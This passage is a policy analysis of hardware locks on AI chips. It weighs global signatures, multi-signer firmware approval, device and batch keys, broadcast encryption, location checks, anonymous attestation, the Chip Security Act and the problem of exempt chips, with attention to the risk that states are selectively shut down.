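Firmware that remains replaceable needs some form of approval. The flexHEG algorithm would accept new firmware once k different authorized signers had signed it. If the signers were in different countries, a single court could not order a targeted update the way the California court did. An attacker would have to steal several keys instead of one.

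An accepted update can change the list of signers or k, the number of signatures required, so the protection can be weaker than it looks. *Technical Options* also suggests that minor changes, such as adjusting a parameter within a set range, could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Suppose a new system needs signatures from four of five approvers, but a parameter change needs only three. If k counts as a parameter, three approvers can lower the requirement for a new system to three and then install any firmware they like. Changing the approval process should therefore require at least as many signatures as any other update.

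As with per-device licences, requiring several signatures does not stop the signers from agreeing to harm someone else. Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of major states or blocs as approvers, all of whom must consent. They suggest that smaller states could share one key as a bloc. The bloc could then veto an update, but the shared key would not protect a member whose partners had turned against it.

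Requiring unanimous approval has drawbacks. Aarne and Petrie point out that adding approvers slows decisions, and that the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be. Unanimity could also delay an urgent security fix. In their basic design, firmware expires after a period such as three months unless the approvers replace or extend it. Combined with a global signature, this expiry would act as a second off-switch controlled by different people.

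Rival states could also each supply part of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which each of two blocs supplies its own security processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly exempt its own chips by changing only its own processor. But either could stop a rival's chips by making its own processor give a different output, and *Technical Options* acknowledges that adding processors may increase the risk of such sabotage. This makes the design worse for preventing selective shutdown than a single processor that everybody trusts. With three processors that vote, one faulty or hostile processor would be outvoted, though two blocs could still combine against the third.

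### Publishing every update

ShadowHammer-style code could get past several approvers if none of them knew what they were signing. To catch it, they would have to read the source code that programmers wrote and check that the file they were signing was built from it. A reproducible build makes that check possible. The developer fixes every detail of how a computer translates the source code into the finished file, so anyone who repeats the process gets exactly the same file. An approver in Beijing and another in Brussels can each build the firmware and compare its hash with the one they have been asked to sign.

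Chips could also require proof that an update is in a public log before installing it, just as they could for weekly authorizations. A log would expose an update written for one chip, because everyone could see a file that other chips would refuse to load. Anyone who read the code could also see if an update contained a list of serial numbers.

Apple already runs a large service with a similar requirement. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when the relevant updates become available, if that is sooner. It also provides tools for outsiders to examine the software, but planned to publish only part of the security-critical source code.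 AI chips would need a stricter rule that requires publication before installation. With a 90-day delay, a hostile update could stop a rival's chips for most of a three-month pause before outsiders saw the code.

Publishing a security fix early helps attackers, because the fix reveals the flaw it repairs. A 30-day review period would give a government time to look for hidden targets, but it would also give attackers that time to exploit the flaw. Approvers could shorten the period for emergencies, though a hostile majority could then call any update an emergency.

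Chipmakers may also refuse to publish their firmware. *Technical Options* notes that AI chip designs are generally proprietary, which makes it harder for auditors to confirm how their firmware behaves. The separate flexHEG processor would be simpler, and designers could make it open source without revealing trade secrets. This would help auditors check the acceptance rule, but the chip's other processors would still run secret code, and any of them might be able to stop the chip. Publication also would not prevent a rule that slows one state's chips for a plausible reason, because everyone could read the rule and still disagree about its purpose.

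### Apple's non-targetability requirement

Private Cloud Compute has another requirement that resembles non-discrimination, which Apple calls non-targetability. An attacker should not be able to target particular users' data without attempting to compromise the whole system, which others would probably notice. As with a global signature, the attacker should not be able to affect only chosen targets. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, called non-targetability a "really interesting design idea" that was new to machine learning.

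The danger Apple has in mind is that an attacker might take control of one server and then arrange for a certain politician's requests to go there. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding who sent each request:

- The part of a request that Apple's routing equipment can read contains no information that identifies the user or device.
- The device proves that it may use the service with a single-use credential based on a blind signature. In a blind signature, the signer signs a disguised number. The user removes the disguise and has a valid signature, which the signer can't connect with the earlier request.
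- Another company relays the request and conceals the device's internet address from Apple.
- Apple's equipment selects a small group of servers without knowing whose request it is handling, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

An attacker who controlled one server would receive a small and essentially random share of requests. Apple says outsiders could check statistically whether servers were selected fairly. It also photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an independent observer monitors the inspection when the servers arrive at the data centre. These checks make it harder to compromise many servers at once.

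If owners downloaded firmware updates through a relay without identifying themselves, a distributor couldn't send one customer a special version or refuse an update to one country. But once a single public file works on every chip, owners can copy it from one another, so anonymous downloads add little. They also don't prevent code from reading a chip's serial number after installation. Anonymity would be more useful with the time servers that reset a chip's clock, because an operator who can't tell who sent a request can't give a false date only to a rival's chips.

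Apple's system protects the people who use the servers, but not the servers' owner. Apple signs the list of programs that each server may run and approves it for that specific server, so it could withdraw one machine from service while the others continued. This suits Apple, which owned all the servers when the system began, but a global-signature scheme needs to protect the servers' owners.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple now treats every component, from firmware to applications, as capable of breaking its guarantees, so every component must be open to outside inspection. For components that could leak users' data, security hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software. This is encouraging for AI chip schemes because it shows that large companies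 will agree to expose firmware on ordinary AI hardware to outside checks, although Apple was still phasing in the full protections that summer. But Apple alone still approves the software, so users have to trust it not to approve a bad version, and their main protection is that they can inspect what it approves.

### Restricting what future updates may do

Approvers could also bind themselves by building limits on future updates into the chip. Aarne and Petrie consider a ban on rules that favour or disadvantage particular states. They conclude that such a ban would be technically challenging and hard to state precisely enough for a machine to apply.

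The wording is difficult because a rule's effect on a state depends on facts outside the chip. A limit on the size of training runs affects only states with companies large enough to reach it. A rule about one memory design is neutral today but will harm one country if that country buys most of the chips with that design next year. The chip would need data on who owns which hardware and what they use it for, as well as a limit on acceptable differences in burden. Almost every useful safety rule burdens some states more than others, so a strict ban on unequal burdens would also block legitimate rules.

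Banning any reference to a chip's identity is easier to state but still hard to enforce. A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever treat two chips differently. Chips could instead accept only updates that came with a mathematical proof of equal treatment. That might work for a small security program but would be impractical for all of a chip's firmware, much of which has legitimate reasons to read serial numbers, temperatures and other details that vary between chips.

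Designers could also guarantee a minimum amount of computing that no update can take away. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. For example, a small group of chips with limited network connections might always be allowed to run any workload. *Technical Options* warns that choosing the minimum is difficult, because a high one would weaken a pause and a very low one would protect almost nothing. Engineers could not repair flaws in the guaranteed minimum without the owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that major states would accept being limited to this minimum indefinitely, since that would keep them out of advanced AI research.

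Aarne and Petrie think that a ratchet, under which updates can only make rules more permissive, would be relatively feasible. A chip could enforce this itself for a numerical limit. If it allowed training runs of up to 10^25 operations, it would accept an update that raised the limit to 10^26 and reject one that lowered it to 10^24. More complicated rules would be harder to compare. Aarne and Petrie also point out that making updates optional has much the same effect, because owners will install only the updates that benefit them. Owners would then not need to fear that a later version would make their chips report to an outside server.

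Under a ratchet, regulators can't tighten the rules when they discover a new danger, or force owners to fix a flaw that lets them evade the rules. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could make sense after a major AI incident that convinced governments of the danger but left its extent unclear. New chips could start with a ban on all large workloads, and later updates would permit the kinds that proved safe. The first of these chips might go to data centres that only run approved models, since nearly all other chips would still be unrestricted. Even the original limit could become too loose, because better algorithms might eventually make computations below it dangerous.

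A ratchet also permits favouritism, because an update can loosen the rules for one party only. For example, the ratchet would allow an update that let one country's military run its chips without the weekly signature. A hardwired acceptance rule prevents this. With both protections in place, nobody can exempt an ally from the pause, and a rival can refuse firmware that would disable its chips.

An attacker could still hide a shutdown in an update that the rival wants. Rollback protection, which uses a counter to prevent owners from restoring old firmware with weaker rules, would also prevent the rival from removing the hostile update. If the acceptance rule is in hardware, however, the rest of the firmware no longer has to enforce the pause, so designers could let owners return to any earlier version. The rival could then reinstall firmware that worked, unless the hostile update had damaged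 the chips or blocked the reinstallation.

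## Whether device keys, batch keys and location checks allow selective shutdown

Fixing the acceptance rule in hardware doesn't protect owners from selective shutdown if the rule can distinguish between chips. Nvidia's AI chips already contain a key that such a rule could use. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of the chips' security, Nvidia burns a secret device key into each chip during manufacture. The key is different on every chip, and nobody can change it later.

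### Why chips have their own keys

Device keys allow remote attestation, where a chip proves to someone elsewhere that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. Attestation matters most for confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a cloud customer's data and models so that the cloud company can't read them. Without a key that only a genuine chip has, a dishonest cloud company could fool the customer with software that imitates a chip. Secure boot doesn't need device keys, because all chips of a model can check their firmware against the same manufacturer's key. Nvidia's chips have authenticated their firmware since the V100, but Nvidia added attested boot only with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

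*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how attestation works. When the chip starts, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. The customer's checking program collects a chain of five certificates, signed statements that link this second key to the device key and the device key to Nvidia. The program checks with Nvidia whether any have been revoked. The chip then signs a report containing 64 records, with hashes of its firmware and settings, and the program compares them with the values Nvidia expects.

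Nvidia runs three online services for this purpose, according to its terms of September 2026. One publishes the known-good states of Nvidia's firmware and drivers, one reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown, and one does the whole comparison and returns a signed pass or fail. Nvidia also collects users' IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify their chips, and promises to delete both when it no longer needs them. These records could be valuable to an attacker, because an update that targets one owner's chips needs a list of those chips' identities.

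### What revoking a certificate stops

Revocation currently stops some services on a chip but not the chip itself. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose chip has a revoked certificate stop using the device and get a replacement, but it does not describe any automatic shutdown. Nvidia's *Evidence Policy* states that the checking software requires a revocation status of "good" by default, so a program run by the customer rejects a chip with a revoked certificate. If the checks succeed, the customer allows the chip to start confidential work. On Google's cloud, this takes a typed command after every restart, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs*.

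*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says instead that the chip releases the keys for a confidential session only after the certificates pass. If that were right, revocation would switch off confidential mode. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which examined Nvidia's driver code, found that the chip and the driver agree on these keys before attestation begins. This makes it more likely that the customer's software enforces revocation, although much of Nvidia's design is secret. In either case, a chip can run without attestation when confidential mode is off.

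Suppose Nvidia revoked the certificates of 10,000 chips belonging to a cloud company in a rival country. The company could no longer sell confidential computing to customers who check the certificates, but it could keep training its own models on the chips. Using another company's checking service would not win those customers back. Intel's can run locally but still gets the revocation status of Nvidia chips from Nvidia. For sites with no outside connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers software that stores copies of the revocation data, so a revocation would take effect there only when those copies were updated.

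Revocation would become more dangerous if chips checked each other's certificates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could help outsiders verify a cluster's size and limit how many chips an owner can join together. If every chip rejected connections from chips with revoked certificates, Nvidia could break up a rival's clusters by revoking their certificates, even though each chip would keep running. The rival could no longer train large models, which need thousands of chips working together. A global signature would not prevent this, because it controls only whether each chip runs.

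### One message that only some chips can use

Device keys can also make a message selective even when every device is sent the same one. In broadcast encryption, a sender encrypts a message so that a large audience can read it, except for receivers the sender has excluded. The receivers don't have to reply, or even be switched on when the sender decides which ones to exclude.

In *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), Naor, Naor and Lotspiech introduced an efficient method called the subset-difference scheme. It places the receivers at the bottom of a binary tree. The sender divides the receivers it wants to reach into groups, each consisting of everyone below one point in the tree except those below a second, lower point. Each group has its own key. The sender encrypts the week's key once for each group, and every receiver in a group can decrypt that group's entry.

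Take eight chips, and suppose that the signers want to exclude chips 1 and 3. They need three entries:

- one for chips 1 and 2, except chip 1
- one for chips 3 and 4, except chip 3
- one for all eight chips, except chips 1 to 4

Chips 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 can each decrypt one entry. Chips 1 and 3 receive the same message but can't decrypt any of it, even with their keys combined. Excluding r chips takes at most 2r − 1 entries, and this example, with r = 2, needs the maximum of three.

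A chip in a large tree belongs to millions of possible groups, so it can't store a key for each. It stores a smaller set of secret numbers and computes the group keys from them with a one-way function. For each point above the chip in the tree, it stores one number for every branch that leaves the path from that point down to the chip. If the tree has 24 levels, that makes 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 numbers, plus one key for weeks when the signers exclude nobody. For N chips, the formula is

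½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1,

which gives 288 + 12 + 1 = 301 when N is 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

To exclude 1,000 of those 16.8 million chips, the signers need at most 1,999 entries. At 16 bytes each, the entries take up about 32 kB, plus some data to show which entry belongs to which group. Each chip needs less than 5 kB for its keys. Excluding a million chips scattered at random through the tree would take at most 32 MB. If the manufacturer had placed all of one country's chips below a single point in the tree, the signers could exclude them with one 16-byte entry.

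AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, uses this scheme. Factories press identical discs in large numbers, so a film studio can't make a disc for one player. Each disc carries a block of encrypted entries, and a player uses its own device keys to obtain the film's key from them. In 2007, after people extracted keys from PC software players, the licensing body excluded those keys from new discs. Owners had to update the affected software to watch new releases, but their older discs still played. If the signers excluded an AI chip, it would similarly keep running until the end of the week and then stop. AACS is evidence that an identical message can exclude chosen devices. It is weaker evidence that the exclusion will last, because attackers soon found newer AACS keys.

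Broadcast encryption would be harder to recognize than a published exclusion list. Someone who examined the chip would find only a circuit that tries to decrypt a message with stored keys, and no comparison of serial numbers. The groups in the message would show that the signers had excluded somebody, but only someone who knew each chip's place in the tree could tell whom.

A scheme passes the test for avoiding this kind of discrimination if an outsider with a laptop can work out from only the message, the date and the signers' public keys whether the message will start a compliant chip. A global signature passes. Broadcast encryption fails because the outsider would also need a chip's secret keys, and an exclusion list fails because the answer depends on the chip's serial number.

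### A different key for each batch

Petrie recommends giving each production batch its own authorization key to limit the damage from a stolen key. This would also let the signers stop a single batch discreetly. With ten batches, they would publish ten signatures a week instead of one.

The signers could stop the seventh batch just by leaving out the seventh signature. They wouldn't have to name anyone or send a hostile message, and they could blame the omission on a technical fault. If a factory had made that batch for one large order, they would be stopping a single company.

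Batches could also follow national borders without anyone planning it, because export controls already send different chip models to different countries. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the United States still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, while Congress is close to banning sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. If each model had its own key, signers could authorize only Blackwell chips. That would stop the H200s, the best Nvidia chips China had bought legally, while the newest American data centres kept running. H200s in other countries would stop too, but the signers might accept that. Blackwell chips smuggled into China would keep running.

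Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random mix of devices, to guard against someone tampering with a whole batch and then buying it. This would also help prevent selective shutdown. With ten equal batches thoroughly mixed, a customer who bought 20,000 chips would usually get between 1,900 and 2,100 from each batch. Leaving out the seventh batch's signature would then shut down about a tenth of every large owner's chips.

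Random mixing would also let the signers reduce everyone's computing without stopping it entirely, which a single global signature doesn't allow. Withholding three of the ten signatures, for example, would cut computing by about 30 percent. But the mix would not stay random. A government that expected the signers to withhold the seventh signature could exchange its chips from that batch for others. Factories also can't mix this year's chips with those they will make in three years, so countries that bought at different times would own different batches.

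Designers can protect against key theft without using batches. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a thief with one key can't unlock any chips. Alternatively, the signers could create ten keys before production starts, and every chip could require all ten signatures. A thief would then need all ten keys, and leaving out one signature would stop every chip. Losing any one key would also stop every chip, so the signers would need good backups.

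The way a manufacturer stores the keys limits how many batches with different keys it can make. Petrie's hardwired keys are part of the pattern that the factory prints on the silicon, so all chips printed from the same pattern have the same key. Changing the pattern for an advanced chip is expensive. If the factory wrote the keys into one-time memory after printing, it could give every chip a different key at almost no cost. Hardwiring therefore makes secret batches less likely, as well as protecting against misconfiguration.

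### Checking where a chip is

Aarne and Petrie note that operators of a region lock choose places rather than devices. The protection this gives owners depends on how precisely the lock can measure location and who can change the list of permitted places.

A chip can put an upper limit on its distance from a server whose location it knows. It sends the server a nonce, which the server signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond of the request, the server is at most 150 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The owner could slow the chip's clock to make a long delay look short, so a region lock needs the same kind of protected clock as a dated signature.

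This method doesn't require a device key, because the chip does the measuring and the server doesn't need to identify which chip sent the nonce. Reporting a chip's location to an exporter or a government does require one. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes servers in several regions that send signals to each chip and time the reply. If all chips replied with the same key, a smuggler could leave one chip in Singapore to answer for thousands in Shenzhen.

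If the factory permanently fixed the permitted areas, the manufacturer, not the signers, would decide which chips the lock stopped, and buyers would know the areas in advance. If the signers could publish a new map each week, they could shut down chips selectively. A message such as "Week 12: run anywhere except China" would do this, since nobody can move a large data centre to another country in a week. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting a US bill on chip smuggling, puts the accuracy of signal timing at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A circle of that radius could contain only one company's data centre, and the signers could stop that company by excluding the area.

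Owners with chips in many countries would be safer under a region lock than under device licences, but states that keep all their chips at home would be hardly any safer. The owners of the reference servers could also stop nearby chips by switching the servers off, because those chips could no longer confirm that they were in a permitted area. A global-signature chip should therefore have no region lock.

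### Stolen, smuggled and missing chips

Giving up identity would make smuggled chips harder to track. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, worth 5 to 7 billion dollars. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 article by Tavenner from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. CNAS points out that neither exporters nor US officials have a reliable way to learn who holds a chip after it leaves the country. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

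A regulator with per-device licences could stop renewing them for the 2,400 chips once an inspector noticed they were missing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that if exporters could find and deactivate chips in countries under export controls, the United States might not need to restrict sales to the countries that smugglers pass through. Buyers in Malaysia would then benefit from an off-switch on their own chips. A global signature offers no such benefit, because smuggled chips run on it like any others.

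A global signature also makes it harder to deal with the missing-chips problem that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which a government hides chips and claims to have lost them. Suppose a government reports that 50,000 chips burned in a warehouse fire. With per-device licences, the other states could accept the story and cancel the licences. If the chips were really in a secret data centre, the government would have to defeat each chip's off-switch before using it. With a global signature, it could use the chips immediately and would need to defeat the off-switches only when a pause began. It could also spend the years before then studying them without inspectors present.

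With a global signature, chips that no outsider knew about would still stop in a pause, unless someone had tampered with them. A regulator with per-device licences must know which chips to refuse, and will keep licensing a chip whose owner secretly uses it for somebody else. A global signature therefore gives up control over who uses chips in normal times but keeps most of its value in the emergency Buterin designed it for. It would be the wrong choice for states that mainly want to stop smuggling.

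Keeping track of chips doesn't require the power to shut them down. States could use device keys to count chips and locate missing ones, then respond to theft with inspections, arrests or trade sanctions. These responses are slower and less certain than cancelling a licence. They also can't be carried out instantly and in secret, which a state worried about selective shutdown would see as an advantage.

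### The Chip Security Act

The United States Congress was considering this kind of tracking in late 2026. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require "chip security mechanisms", which could include regular location checks, and would make exporters report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. An earlier plan by Representative Bill Foster went further. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and to prevent them from starting if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

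The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, concludes that the Act forbids kill switches. It cites a clause that bars interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause means only that the Act would not require a chipmaker to install a kill switch. It does not stop a chipmaker from installing one voluntarily or prevent a later law from requiring one.

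The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes from its text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, exported chips would need a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners could remove incriminating equipment before an inspection they expected.

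The chip industry's public and private statements differ on whether signal-based location checks would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, now a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

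Nvidia has already built much of what the checks would need. TechInformed, citing Reuters, describes a monitoring tool that customers install themselves, which can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia has since released its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to all owners of its data-centre chips. The service can attest the firmware of Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips every day. Its program on the customer's machines only reads data and can't change their settings, so it can't switch the chips off.

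In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Faisal reports that Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. The three presumably include the Chip Security Act. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

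If the Act becomes law, it will create records of where exported American chips are, but it will not give anyone a new way to shut them down. It would still make selective shutdown easier to add later, because the chips would have identifying keys and connect regularly to a server, and the exporter would know which chips were in which country. The only missing part would be the power to refuse a chip permission to run. A state that wanted assurance against selective shutdown would want evidence that a firmware update could not add this power.

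### Keeping identity out of the acceptance rule

The most direct remedy is to let chips keep their device keys but give the acceptance rule no access to them. The circuit that applies the rule would receive only the message, the date, its counter and the signers' public keys, and would not be connected to the memory that holds the device key. Chipmakers already isolate secrets this way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that only one processor on Nvidia's chips can read the device key. The acceptance rule would need a circuit separate from that processor, because a program running on it would not be isolated from the key.

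A program with access to the whole chip could recognize its targets even if the chips had no device keys or serial numbers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how software can tell individual chips apart by measuring small differences in their memory timing, without using any key from the manufacturer. Designers should specify what information may enter the acceptance circuit rather than listing forbidden identifiers, because such a list would always be incomplete.

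Inspectors would have to confirm that the factory built the circuit as designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, and taking detailed images of at least some of them to compare with the design. Such a sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered chip if 1,000 had been altered, and over 99 percent if 5,000 had. Running the chips is a weaker test than imaging them, because an altered chip would accept the normal weekly signature like any other chip, and a hidden second key that exempted it from a pause would show only in the circuitry.

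Excluding device secrets also reduces security. Petrie suggests adding some circuits that don't rely on cryptography, in case someone learns to break it. Each of these circuits would share 10,000 secret bits with the signers and require 50 of them, chosen at random, before accepting a licence. Like Petrie's backup blocks with shared secret keys, these circuits would not accept a global signature. A global-signature chip could instead require signatures made with several public-key methods, some resistant to quantum computers, but all of these methods would still depend on cryptography.

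### Attestation without identification

Owners may still need to prove that their chips are genuine, for example to a cloud customer or a treaty inspector. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen's *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004) describes how to do this without identifying the chip. The manufacturer signs a secret number inside the chip without learning it. The chip later uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a secret signed by the manufacturer, which every genuine chip can do.

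A checker may also need to recognize a chip it has seen before. The chip can therefore attach a pseudonym, B^f, where f is the chip's secret and B is a number computed from a name the checker chooses. The chip always gives the same pseudonym for the same name. Checkers that use different names can't match the pseudonyms they receive. If someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, the checker can compute B^f and reject anyone who uses that pseudonym.

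This form of revocation does not work against a thief who never reveals the secret. Brickell and Li addressed the problem in 2007 with Enhanced Privacy ID, or EPID, which Intel adopted. If a checker suspects a chip, it can add one of the chip's past signatures to a revocation list. From then on, each chip must prove that it did not produce any signature on the list. Chips with no signature on the list can prove this without identifying themselves, but the suspected chip can't.

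Anonymity therefore does not prevent selective shutdown. Suppose chips had to give an anonymous proof each week to keep running. If a hostile checker could identify a rival's data centre, perhaps by its internet address, it could save one signature from every chip there and add them all to the revocation list. The rival's chips would then fail every check, even though the checker never learned their serial numbers. Excluding 10,000 chips this way would require every other chip to give 10,000 extra proofs at each check, which might deter the attacker. But EPID also lets the operator revoke a whole group of devices with one entry, so an EPID group is as dangerous as a production batch with its own key.

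Anonymous attestation is better suited to counting chips than to authorizing them. An inspector could choose a new name for each annual count and ask every chip in a country to respond. Each chip would have exactly one pseudonym for that year, so the government couldn't count a chip twice to hide a loss, and the inspector couldn't follow individual chips from year to year. If records showed the country had bought 100,000 chips and only 98,000 responded, the inspector would know 2,000 were missing but not which ones. The government could still connect chips in a secret data centre to the network for the day of the count, so the inspector would also have to time the replies or visit the sites.

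## Chips that run without the signature

A country could pass a count of its registered chips and still own exempt chips, which can do the same work as compliant ones but run without the global signature. The definition of non-discrimination doesn't cover exempt chips because it compares only compliant ones.

Suppose countries A and B have equal computing power, with a million chips each, but 50,000 of A's chips can run without the signature. If the signers withhold it, A still has 50,000 working chips and B has none. The discrimination comes from a decision made years earlier about which chips would get the lock, even though the signers did nothing to single out B.

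A chip can be exempt for any of these reasons:

- It is older than the scheme.
- Its maker never joined the scheme.
- A government ordered it for its military without the lock.
- It accepts a hidden second key as well as the signers' keys.
- Its owner has defeated the lock.

### Chips made before the scheme

When the scheme began, nearly every AI chip in the world would be exempt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total capacity of leading AI chips sold by January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If world capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, chips without it would fall below 10 percent of total capacity in the fourth year and below 1 percent in the seventh. A state that stocked up on chips just before the scheme began would keep an advantage for much of that time.

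Aarne and Petrie propose using chipmakers' records to take a census of existing chips. Makers could then recall some of the chips and retrofit them. They expect the census to have high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres. But they think it would be very hard to prove that no government has a secret data centre, since a government may be able to make its companies falsify their records.

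A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to power off any AI hardware that inspectors can't adequately verify. Inspectors or approved devices would continually check that it stays off. This could cover old chips during a pause, but it is the kind of legal shutdown Buterin distrusts, and a government could exempt its own army.

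Gaming chips would stay exempt under Buterin's plan. Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie think the exemption is acceptable because a state or large company that tried to collect enough gaming chips for a big cluster would be easy to notice.

### Chips from makers outside the scheme

Huawei is the most important chipmaker that might not adopt the signature. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s, about 3 percent of the 4.5 million shipped by the five companies listed in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million.

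If all the other makers had fitted the lock and Huawei had not, a pause would have stopped 97 percent of that quarter's new capacity, which meets Buterin's goal of a 90 to 99 percent cut. But Buterin expected the remainder to be laptops and other small devices scattered around the world, whereas this remainder would be data-centre chips, mostly in one country. Huawei's customers would go from having 3 percent of the new computing power to having nearly all of what still ran. A pause can therefore meet the target for the total cut without being even-handed.

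Three percent is also a lot of computing power. If each of the 132,000 H100-equivalents sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, together they could perform 10^25 operations in a little over two days. EU law presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. Real performance would probably be lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) warns that rated speeds may not reflect what Huawei's chips achieve in practice, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still ahead in the most demanding work in July 2026.

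The exempt share could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and that its Ascend 950PR performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says the next model, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 and Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

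The lock might help Huawei win those markets. A government that feared a pause could buy unlocked chips as insurance, even if they were slower. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development, and a compulsory lock could have the same effect.

China could join the scheme and have Huawei fit the lock. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no mechanism inside the chips can stop a country with its own chip production from making unlocked ones later. They are somewhat reassured that leaving this way would be gradual, giving other states time to react, and that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ansari expects this concentration of manufacturing to end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Since locked chips are unlikely to be widespread before late 2031, the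 pessimistic date leaves almost no margin.

### Finding exempt chips by random inspection

Buterin argues that exemptions are harder to add to a hardware lock than to a legal shutdown, and that random inspections could verify the lock. A government can exempt its army from a law overnight, but to get around a hardware lock it must already have unlocked chips or a way to unlock the ones it has. A government can arrange either in advance, so the argument depends on whether inspectors would detect those preparations.

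If a share p of the chips is exempt and inspectors examine n chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one exempt chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of the chips are exempt, inspecting 299 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one exempt chip. That number is practically the same whether there are a hundred thousand chips or 15 million. However, 1 percent of 15 million is 150,000 chips, enough for a very large data centre, so inspectors would want to detect much smaller shares, which would take more inspections.

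| Exempt share of the chips on the inspectors' list | Random inspections needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |
| Zero, because the exempt chips are not on the list | No number is enough |

Even 30,000 inspections might be affordable for a treaty that governs hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But inspectors would have to choose individual chips from a complete list, rather than buildings. If all the exempt chips were in 5 of the world's 500 large data centres, inspectors who visited 50 data centres at random would have only a 41 percent chance of entering at least one of those 5, however many chips they checked in each.

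The last row of the table is the main difficulty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can only confirm the presence of chips they have a record of. An owner who keeps exempt chips off the record can therefore let inspectors into every site they ask to see without revealing those chips.

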